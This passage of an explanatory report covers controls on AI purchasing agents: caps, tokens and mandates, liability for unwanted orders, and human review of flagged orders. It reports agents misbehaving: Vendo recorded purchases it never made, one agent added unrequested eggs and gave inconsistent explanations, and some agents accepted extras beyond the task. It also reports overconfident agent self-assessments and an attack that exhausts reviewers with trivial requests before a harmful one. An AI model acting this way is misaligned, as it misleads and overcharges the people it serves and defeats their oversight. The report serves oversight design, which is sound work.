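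The remaining situation, contaminated data, is the most relevant to ordering. Suppose a store sells an average of 20 cases of yogurt a day, but on one day in ten a fault records 20 extra cases that nobody bought. The forecast settles at 22 cases a day, and more data won't correct it, because a tenth of the new records are wrong too. A cap anywhere between 18 and 22 brings the forecast closer to the truth. A cap of 18.5, for example, leaves it wrong by 1.5 cases instead of 2.

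This range changes if demand depends on the day. If customers want 30 cases on Saturdays, a single cap has to be at least 28 to be safe all week, which is too high to restrict a weekday order based on the forecast of 22. Limits should therefore vary with known patterns in demand.

These theorems cover simple statistical methods such as linear regression, and nobody has tested them on language-model buyers. Still, an agent that has lost its order records or acts on a forged email resembles an algorithm with contaminated data. Its mistakes can be large and won't shrink as sales records accumulate, so a loose cap is useful. For a well-tested forecasting system with clean records, a tight cap would mostly block good orders.

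Chen and colleagues' model reduces an excessive decision to the cap, but a purchasing system can also hold the whole order. Suppose a wholesaler needs 28 cases of yogurt and the agent orders 280. If the system cuts the order to a cap of 60, the wholesaler gets 32 cases too many. If it holds the order, the wholesaler gets no yogurt until someone reviews the order. For fresh food, it may be better to send the reduced order and alert a person. The system should always hold an order to an unapproved supplier, because a reduced order would still go to that supplier.

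### Controls that companies already have

Companies limited employees' spending long before they used AI, and many of the same controls can be applied to buying agents. Under *delegated authority*, each employee may commit the company to spending up to a set amount. At the wholesaler, a clerk might approve orders of up to $1,000, a purchasing manager up to $10,000, and a director anything larger.

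The agent needs its own entry in this list and its own login. If it uses the purchasing manager's account, it gets the manager's $10,000 limit, and the records no longer show which orders the manager placed. An employee should also be responsible for the agent's entry, so that someone has to explain why its limit is $5,000.

Under *separation of duties*, different people order goods, record their arrival and pay for them, so an employee needs help from at least one colleague to steal by inventing an order. An agent can cause the same loss without dishonesty. The vending-machine agent Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made. If such an agent also confirmed deliveries and released payments, its false records would agree with one another.

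Giving the three tasks to three agents may add little protection if the agents make the same mistakes. If two checking agents each miss 20% of wrong orders and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If they run on the same model and fail on the same orders, they still miss 20%. The delivery record in particular should come from someone who can see the goods, such as the warehouse worker who counts the cases.

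*Invoice matching*, the comparison of order, delivery record and invoice described earlier, also stops a second invoice for the same delivery. It can't catch a mistaken order, and it works poorly for electricity or software subscriptions because no one receives and counts physical goods.

Most companies accept small differences between an invoice and its order, since investigating a missing dollar costs more than a dollar. With a tolerance of 2%, the wholesaler would pay an $816 invoice for an $800 order without investigating. If every supplier overcharged by 2%, the wholesaler would lose $16,000 a day. The software should add up the differences for each supplier, because a supplier whose invoices are always slightly too high has probably noticed the tolerance.

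### Cards, tokens and signed mandates

Payment companies can also enforce limits. A *single-use card* is a card number that works for one payment, often with a maximum amount and an expiry date. If the agent has a $900 card for the yogurt order, it can't pay $9,000 with that card or use it again tomorrow. But ten cards of $4,900 recreate the order-splitting problem, so the software that issues the cards also needs to cap total spending across them.

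A payment limit may also take effect too late, because many suppliers deliver first and invoice afterwards. If the agent orders $9,000 of yogurt on those terms, the card's limit can't block the order because nothing is charged when it goes out. Refusing to pay later doesn't cancel the order, and the wholesaler may still owe the money.

An *access token* is data that a program presents to prove it has permission to use an account. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes how a token can allow a purchase that the user has forbidden. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent still has a valid token from weeks earlier that permits checkout, so the retailer accepts its order. The instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent, and the retailer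 never receives it.

Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that the retailer and the payment service can also check. For the shirt, the limits would allow the agent to search for 15 minutes but forbid it to buy anything or pass its buying power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. For the yogurt order, a token might allow only one purchase from one supplier, for up to $900, within the next hour.

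Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called *mandates*. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a mandate for the exact goods and price. A buyer who will be away signs one in advance with conditions, such as a maximum price. The cryptographic signature lets others check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since. In a dispute, the records can show what information each party received.

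An agent can stay within a signed mandate and still make a bad purchase. Suppose the purchasing manager signs a mandate for up to 60 cases of yogurt at no more than $33 each. If the agent fails to count the 40 cases already on order and buys 60 more, it has followed the mandate but left the wholesaler with 32 cases it doesn't need. Mandates help most when an agent exceeds clear instructions or when there is a dispute about what the buyer agreed to. They can't correct a wrong stock count, and someone still has to choose sensible limits.

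Industry is writing most of these rules. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that a 40-member industry body governs the standard that agents use to spend money, and that the US government had issued no rules of its own by late August. According to Luitel, the AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for proving that a user authorized an agent. The bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instructions to those of the retailer and the payment service, which the shirt buyer would need.

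Consumers can also limit their losses by giving an agent a separate account with a small balance, as Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* suggests. The balance is a hard limit as long as the account can't be overdrawn. This is less practical for a wholesaler that spends $800,000 a day, though it could work for small categories such as office supplies. Kiplinger's main source, the head of the identity-verification company Nametag, says banks treat an agent's purchases as ones the customer authorized. According to the article, American Express was the only card company offering protection against mistaken AI purchases in November 2026. A business would have to check whether that protection covers its cards.

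### Who pays when an order exceeds the limits

Suppose the wholesaler's 60-case limit fails and the agent orders 280 cases. In most cases the wholesaler will probably have to pay, because an internal limit does not bind a supplier that had no way of knowing about it.

In the United States, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. In an example close to the wholesaler's, the act's drafters explained that if a company programs its computer to order goods when stock reaches a certain level, the resulting purchase order counts as the company's own act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*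 concludes that today's shopping agents can probably bind their users to contracts too.

The act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct them. This could help a person who types 280 instead of 28 on a supplier's automated order page. According to the drafters' comments, this rule doesn't cover an error by the program itself, so the wholesaler can't use it to undo an order placed by its own agent. The general law of mistake still applies, and it is more favorable to the buyer when the seller had reason to notice the error.

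Another of the act's rules is more useful to the wholesaler. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The wholesaler could agree with its yogurt supplier that any order above 60 cases needs a confirmation code from a named employee. If the supplier then ships 280 cases without asking for the code, the wholesaler has a good argument that it doesn't have to pay.

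A business can lose the argument that an order was unauthorized if it keeps and sells the goods. Doing so can amount to *ratification*, which means accepting a deal after the fact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) lists ratification among the principles that could bind companies to contracts their AI agents negotiate. If the wholesaler wants to reject the 280 cases of yogurt, it should tell the supplier at once and not sell any of them.

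The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a similar approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under the text in the edition with commentary (UNCITRAL, 2025), an automated system's action is attributed to whoever the parties have agreed on. Without an agreement, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the outcome was unexpected. The wholesaler might still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but the model law leaves that claim to other rules.

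An optional article gives the buyer some protection. The supplier can't rely on an unexpected order if two conditions hold:

- the buyer could not reasonably have expected the system to place it
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it

An order for 28,000 cases from a wholesaler that sells 140 a week would very likely meet the second condition. An order for 280 might not, since it could be for a promotion. The first condition may become harder to meet as evidence about buying agents accumulates. For example, a company that knows its agent sometimes forgets open orders will struggle to argue that a duplicate order was impossible to foresee.

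Courts have decided little so far. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The court lifted a temporary order that had kept the assistant out of Amazon's store, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, gains access to Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person".

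That reasoning fits the view that an agent's orders count as its user's own, but the case concerned a law against unauthorized computer access, not contracts. The court noted that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

Businesses can agree with their suppliers in advance on a buying agent's limits and what happens if it exceeds them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses written for the European Law Institute, a legal research body that had not adopted the draft as of May 2026. The basic clause makes each business responsible for what its own system does. Optional clauses release the business from an "unexpected outcome", which the contract can define as any action outside its stated limits.

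Such a clause would make the wholesaler's internal cap bind the supplier too. If the contract states that the agent may order at most 60 cases at a time, the wholesaler could reject the order for 280. One version of the clause requires the buyer to give prompt notice or accept the order, so a wholesaler that discovers the error when the truck arrives four days later may be too late. The supplier may also ask for a higher price to take on this risk.

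The draft allows the contract to list which systems each side may use. Under one option, a business that uses an unlisted system bears the consequences of everything that system does, must compensate the other side for any losses, and can lose the protection for unexpected outcomes. If the list names particular agents, the wholesaler has to update it before switching to a new one.

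## Which orders to send to a person

Someone has to decide what happens to an order that breaks a hard limit, and orders within the limits can also be wrong. The wholesaler's reviewer has time for 160 of the day's 1,000 orders, so the software has to choose which ones to show.

### What a review is worth

A review pays for itself if

p × c × L > r + d

Here p is the chance that the order is wrong, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and L is the loss the wholesaler avoids by stopping a wrong order (in the earlier formulas, L was the lead time). The review costs r, and delaying the order costs d.

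At the wholesaler, c is 0.6, L is $400 and r is $2. If the reviewer checks orders after they have gone out, during the two hours of free cancellation, no order has to wait, so d is zero. A review then saves more than it costs if p is above 2/(0.6 × 400), which is about 0.83%, or one order in 120. The average order has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so reviewing all 1,000 loses $800 a day.

Now suppose the software flags 50 orders, including three of the day's five wrong ones, so 6% of the flagged orders are wrong. Reviewing them costs $100 and saves 3 × 0.6 × $400 = $720, so the wholesaler gains $620 a day.

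The rule applies to each additional order, not to the average order under review. Suppose the wholesaler fills the rest of the reviewer's day with 110 less suspicious orders, which contain one wrong order every two days. These extra reviews cost $220 a day and save $120. All the reviews together still save more than they cost, but the daily gain falls from $620 to $520. The extra reviews are worth doing only if the reviewer would otherwise have nothing to do.

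*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents, and notes that reviewers can also introduce errors. If the wholesaler's reviewer wrongly stops 1% of good orders and each wrong stop costs $100 in lost sales, a review costs almost $1 more on average. The chance of error at which a review breaks even then rises from 0.83% to about 1.2%.

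### When waiting costs more than the error

Some suppliers treat an order as binding on receipt, so the reviewer has to approve it before it goes out. Suppose the yogurt order misses the supplier's daily deadline while it waits for approval. The 90 cases in stock and on order then have to last until tomorrow's order arrives. Customers will want about 100 by then, so the wholesaler loses the sale of about 10 cases, or $95.

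If a review is certain to cause this delay, it pays only when the order is at least 40% likely to be wrong, because (2 + 95)/240 = 0.40. If the order has a 10% chance of missing the deadline, d is $9.50 and the break-even error rate falls to 4.8%. The wholesaler's flagged orders are wrong 6% of the time, so holding one is worthwhile if its chance of missing the deadline is below about 13%.

The same suspicion can therefore justify holding one order and not another. If the warehouse has two weeks of canned beans, an order for more can wait until tomorrow with almost no harm. The yogurt order can wait if it is nine in the morning, but perhaps not if the deadline is ten minutes away.

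### Signals that an order deserves a look

A signal is useful if it is more common among wrong orders than among right ones. Suppose 40% of wrong orders, but only 1% of right ones, are for more than twice the usual quantity. On an average day, this signal flags two wrong orders and about ten right ones, so 17% of flagged orders are wrong. At the wholesaler's costs, flagged orders are wrong often enough to justify a review even if the signal is only 1.7 times as common among wrong orders as among right ones.

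**Order value** matters because larger orders can lose more money. On average, a wrong order costs the wholesaler half the order's value. If that holds at every size, and large orders are wrong as often as small ones, reviewing any order above about $1,330 is worth the cost, even if nothing about it looks suspicious. An $80 order would need an 8.3% chance of being wrong to justify a review.

**Departure from past quantities** finds errors such as 280 cases instead of 28, but the result depends on what the order is compared with. Today's correct order for 28 cases is 40% above average daily sales, so a simple rule might flag it, whereas comparing it with the formula's answer would not. If the agent keeps ordering 68 and 88 cases because it has lost its records, a rolling average of past orders soon rises to 78 and the orders look normal, so expected sales are a safer comparison. The software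 should also flag unusually small orders, in case the stock count is too high.

**A new supplier** has no delivery record, and its bank details and claims may be false. **A new product** has no sales history. The car-parts buyers improved on their software for new products, so a reviewer may also catch more of the errors there. These signals overlap, because a new product from a new supplier also has no past order quantities. Software that counts this as three separate warnings will overstate the risk.

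**Irreversibility** raises the loss from a mistake because nobody can reduce it later. If the wholesaler can't return or resell an $800 order of printed packaging, a mistake costs $800 instead of $400. The break-even chance of error falls to 0.42%, which is below the average error rate, so every such order is worth reviewing. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies the same idea in a procurement example. Routine reorders go out without review, but a proposal for a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director with the evidence about the supplier and the rule that triggered the review.

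They also built a prototype in which the supply-chain agents made an average of 9.3 requests for human review per run. A script approved every request, so the runs show how many reviews such a design can require but not how well people would do them.

*Flowr*, the supermarket design, combines several signals. Bandara and colleagues instruct its procurement agent to flag a product if any of these is true:

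- the demand forecast has a confidence score below 0.70
- no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80
- demand is more than 40% above its four-week average

In their sample output of eight products, the agent flagged only rice, whose usual supplier had a low reliability score, and avocados, for which a promotion had raised demand by 52%. The rules don't depend on an order's value, so the agent flagged the $399 avocado order but not a $5,890 order for bread. At the wholesaler's error rate and costs, the bread order's value alone would justify a review.

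Flagging two products in eight may be manageable in a small sample, but flagging the same share of the wholesaler's orders would produce 250 cases a day, far more than one reviewer can read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating how many cases any flagging rate would send to people before adopting it. *Flowr*'s rules are also part of the agent's instructions, and like spending limits, they would be safer in ordinary software.

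### Can the agent judge its own orders?

The 0.70 threshold in *Flowr* applies to the demand forecast, which can be uncertain even when the order is sensible. A business could instead ask the agent how likely the whole order is to be right. If the agent's answers were accurate, the wholesaler should review every order rated below about 99.2%, because its break-even chance of error is 0.83%. A 70% threshold would release orders that the agent had given a 25% chance of being wrong.

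Language models are rarely that precise. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones. On a test about how long people live, the models without a special reasoning mode gave rounded figures 91% of the time. An agent that reports 95% for every order would send all 1,000 to the reviewer.

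The best models do better on short questions. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its stated probability of being right and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

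However, purchasing takes many steps, and confidence is less reliable for long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to judge finished solutions to 100 programming tasks.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

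The predictions also barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Asking the agents to look for faults, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the overconfidence. A wholesaler could likewise ask its agent, "What could be wrong with this order?" Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps they had taken. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that agents became overconfident when they used tools that return unreliable evidence, such as web search, which a buying agent may need to find suppliers.

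If a business tells an agent to ask a person whenever it is unsure, how often it asks can depend on the model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate its prediction was and estimated the accuracy at which it would ask a person half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models tended to ask even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. Replacing one model with another could therefore send reviewers more orders than they can check, or almost none, even if the instructions stay the same.

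Models make better choices when they are told the costs. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, and gave it more room to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers that knew the error rate and the costs switched near the break-even point from checking nothing to checking everything. Current models can evidently apply a rule like p × c × L > r + d, but they lack a reliable value for p, and software can do the multiplication without them.

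Past orders can supply that value. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents overconfident but their scores still useful for ranking, so a business can compare the scores with what actually happened. Suppose the wholesaler audits 10,000 old orders and finds the following:

| Stated confidence | Orders | Wrong | Actual chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
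| 99% or more | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 95% to 98% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Below 95% | 200 | 12 | 6% |

The wholesaler should review the orders in the lower two rows, because their actual chance of error is above 0.83%. Those rows contain about 100 orders a day, including three of the five wrong ones. A full audit would be expensive, so the wholesaler might check every doubtful order and only a sample of the rest. It would have to repeat the audit after changing the model.

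Training can also improve the confidence scores. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on the outcomes of its own tasks, including purchases in a simulated online shop. Before training, the model's scores were no better than chance at telling successful purchases from failed ones. After training, a successful purchase scored higher than a failed one 85% of the time. In another simulated environment, the model mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it remained poor at telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart.

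Even a well-calibrated agent will miss some errors because nothing in its information points to them. If it has lost the record of 40 cases already on the way, it will identify an ordinary shortage, and if it has accepted a forged letter, it will treat the order as properly authorized. It may report 99% confidence in either case. Stated confidence is therefore a reasonable addition to the other signals, but a poor reason to release an order that they have flagged.

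### How long an order waits

A correct decision is little use if it comes after the two-hour cancellation window. Suppose the reviewer can handle 20 orders an hour and the software sends λ orders an hour. If orders arrive at random and review times are *exponential* (many short, a few long), the share of orders still undecided t hours after arriving is

e^(−(20 − λ)t)

| Flagged orders per hour | Average time to a decision | Orders that miss the two-hour window |
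|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | Almost none |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 0.005% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | About 2% |
| 19 | 60 minutes | About 14% |
| 20 or more | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

Going from 18 to 19 orders an hour makes late decisions about seven times as common, because a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no chance to catch up after a bad half hour. The wholesaler's 50 flagged orders a day come to only about six an hour, so decisions on them would hardly ever be late.

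The formula describes a queue that has been running for a long time, with a reviewer who reads every order in turn, even those already too late. A reviewer who starts each morning with an empty list would miss fewer orders than the table shows.

Uneven review times make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who check AI's work:

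average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time, and v is the variance of the review times divided by m². If review times are exponentially distributed, v is 1, so with 18 orders an hour the average wait before a review starts is 9 × 1 × 3 = 27 minutes. Suppose instead that 95% of reviews take two minutes and the other 5% take 22, because the reviewer has to phone the supplier. The average review still takes three minutes, but the average wait rises to 42 minutes. Passing the phone calls to a colleague would stop them from holding up the quick decisions.

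Adding a second reviewer who works from the same list cuts the average wait before a review by far more than half. With 19 orders an hour, the wait falls from 57 minutes to less than one.

Alerts don't arrive independently, because one fault can produce many of them. Suppose the agent loses its order records at ten o'clock and flagged orders jump to 60 an hour. The reviewer clears 20 an hour, so by eleven 40 orders are waiting and a new one will wait two hours. From then on, the reviewer reaches every new alert after the cancellation window has closed, just when most alerts are likely to be real errors. Grouping alerts by cause helps, because one decision can then settle dozens of orders.

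*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the business has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The limit may need to be well below 20 an hour, because tired reviewers miss more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) proposes that the threshold for flagging should depend on how much people have already reviewed. For instance, if the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the wholesaler's break-even chance of error doubles to 1.7%.

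When the list is too long, the reviewer should start with the order most worth reviewing, which may not be the oldest. Reviewing an order with a 2% chance of error and a possible loss of $2,500 is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,500 = $30. Reviewing one with a 6% chance of error and a possible loss of $400 is worth $14.40. The software can put the first order ahead of the second, unless the second is about to become binding and the first can wait.

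### When nobody answers in time

The system needs a default for orders that no reviewer responds to in time. In a procurement example from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses them if no manager responds. Besanson argues that releasing orders after the deadline would cancel the review requirement whenever reviewers are overloaded.

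Refusal is safest when the supplier or the product is in doubt, but ten minutes gives the reviewer little time. Even at the wholesaler's rate of six flagged orders an hour, up to a tenth would expire before the reviewer decided. If most flagged orders are correct, most of the orders the system refuses are also correct.

When a quantity is doubtful, the software can release a smaller order instead. Suppose the agent orders 280 cases of yogurt, the formula gives 28, and nobody answers the request for review. The larger order may be a mistake, or an upcoming promotion may create demand for the other 252 cases. The table shows the approximate cost of each choice.

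| If nobody answers | The order is a mistake | The promotion is real |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the order | $95 in lost sales | $2,490 in lost sales |
| Release all 280 cases | $860 to hold the surplus | Nothing |
| Release 28 cases | Nothing | $2,390 in lost sales |

Releasing 28 cases beats refusing the order in both situations. It also beats releasing all 280 unless the promotion is at least 26% likely to be real. If a reviewer could still order the other 252 cases the next morning, the smaller order would be better still. The company has to work out the safe quantity, like the cap on quantity, from its own records.

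An order that is already with the supplier goes ahead unless it is cancelled. The wholesaler can have software cancel any flagged order that nobody has reviewed after an hour and 50 minutes, and order the safe quantity instead. Cancellation is free to the wholesaler but makes work for the supplier, who may stop offering it if this happens every day.

A late or hurried reviewer can also make a mistake, such as typing 820 when correcting 280 to 28. In Besanson's design, if a person changes an order, the system checks it against the limits again before sending it.

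## How to keep approvers from waving orders through

In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith gave his AI agent a photo of his shopping list. The agent filled an online grocery cart, Smith checked out, and 72 eggs arrived at his house, though there were none on his list. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that when Smith asked for an explanation, the agent replied, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4," meaning four cartons of 18. It suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith said there was no such line, it said it had added them without any reason.

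This purchase had an approval step, since Smith placed the order himself. But a shopping cart lists what the agent chose, and an item nobody asked for looks like all the others. A checkout page that marked the eggs as not on the shopping list would have made the error much easier to see.

An approval gate is worth paying for only if the reviewer stops enough bad orders. Reviewing the wholesaler's 50 flagged orders costs $100 a day. Three of those orders are wrong, and catching each one saves $400, so the review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least 100/(3 × 400), or about 8%, of the wrong orders.

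### Why people approve bad orders

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored simulated flight instruments, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. A purchasing reviewer can make the same mistakes by not noticing that the agent failed to order bread, or by approving a mistaken order for 280 cases of yogurt.

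Attention also fades when little happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. At the wholesaler, 0.5% of all orders are wrong, compared with 6% of flagged orders, so flagging may improve the reviewer's catch rate as well as save time.

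An automated system can be harder to supervise when its reliability is constant than when it varies. In a 1993 study, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people operate a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. They caught nearly all of the failures when watching the system was their only task. A clerk who reviews orders between phone calls is therefore more likely to miss errors than one who spends half an hour only on reviewing.

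Long use of automation can also weaken the skills needed to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators get less practice as the machine improves but still have to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening with AI agents, though theirs is a position paper and much of its evidence on agents comes from early studies and people's own accounts. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of them before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall. At the wholesaler, someone who hasn't worked out an order for two years may not notice that 68 cases is too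 many.

Reviewers also have a reason to hurry. If the yogurt order misses its deadline, the shelf is empty within days and everyone knows who held the order. The surplus from a wrongly approved order turns up later, and people can blame the agent for it.

### Permission requests from AI agents

The largest body of data on approvals comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to ask its user before running most commands. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can delete almost anything on a computer.

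Users who approved most commands may still have been paying attention, because most of the commands were probably harmless. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them.

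The testers did worse as their sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading what they approve after many similar requests. Testers who click without reading also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which may explain some of the drop.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them, and people probably review commands more carefully when their own files are at risk.

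The table applies a range of catch rates to the wholesaler's 50 flagged orders, assuming the reviewer never blocks a good one.

| Catch rate | Flagged orders approved | Daily gain from review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% | $1,100 |
| 60% | 96.4% | $620 |
| 13.6% | 99.2% | $63 |
| 5% | 99.7% | −$40 |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and a nearly useless one differ by less than six percentage points, so a manager can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is reading the orders. The manager also needs to know how many of the approved orders were wrong.

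New Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose above 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned that watching for trouble works better than approving each command. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The two groups are also hard to compare because people who dislike the agent stop using it long before their 750th session.

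The wholesaler's reviewer can interrupt in a similar way by watching orders during the two hours of free cancellation.

The study closest to purchasing is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34 participants who were asked to approve each action individually, about a third accepted $12 travel insurance and about a third accepted a $25 airport lounge pass, neither of which was part of the task. Some may have accepted the insurance because they liked the idea and weren't spending real money. But an agent that buys sensible extras is still exceeding its instructions, and the charges accumulate.

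Participants in all versions of the experiment reported feeling highly in control. Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They often missed the defects while highly confident. They made generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have revealed the defects, or misread that evidence. In purchasing, a generic check of an order for 68 cases of yogurt would be to check the supplier's name and the total price, which would miss the error because it shows up only in the list of open orders.

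### How far this applies to purchasing

None of these experiments tested professional buyers. The wholesaler's reviewer has some advantages over a programmer. Reviewing orders can be a job in itself, whereas the programmer is trying to finish something else. The 50 flagged orders are spread over a day, and the reviewer can compare a quantity with a formula's answer, which a programmer usually can't do with a line of code.

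But Anthropic's testers missed obviously dangerous commands, and a wrong order often looks ordinary. If the warehouse has 50 cases of yogurt and the system requests another 68, a reviewer may see nothing odd.

The 13.6% figure therefore shows what can go wrong but doesn't predict results in a warehouse, and the wholesaler's assumed 60% could be too optimistic. A business can measure its own catch rate by planting test orders.

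### Fewer requests

Companies that sell AI agents now broadly want people to approve fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a submission to the US government in which Microsoft argued for asking people to approve only high-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic and Perplexity, in their own submissions, called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. All three companies also benefit commercially when their agents interrupt customers less.

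*Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates the argument for fewer requests by simulating a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the software sent the reviewer 72% of all actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when it sent everything. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so although it shows that extra reviews can do harm, it doesn't show how many reviews are too many.

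An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In one version of the simulation, the reviewer started to tire after 25 reviews. When the software sent nearly every routine action to that reviewer, a malicious request that followed 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. A supplier could try this by making dozens of trivial price changes that each trigger a review, then making a large one.

Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval requests may not help much on its own. In one group, an AI model approved some actions and left ten for participants to decide. These participants accepted 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for those who faced all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so a reduction could still help someone who faces hundreds.

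Another group wrote rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "ask before spending money". This reduced the average number of requests to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything individually. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. The researcher assigned some of this group separately from the others, which weakens the comparison. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. For the wholesaler, "block any product we have never bought" is a more useful rule than "ask about unusual products", if exceptions are rare enough for a purchasing manager to handle.

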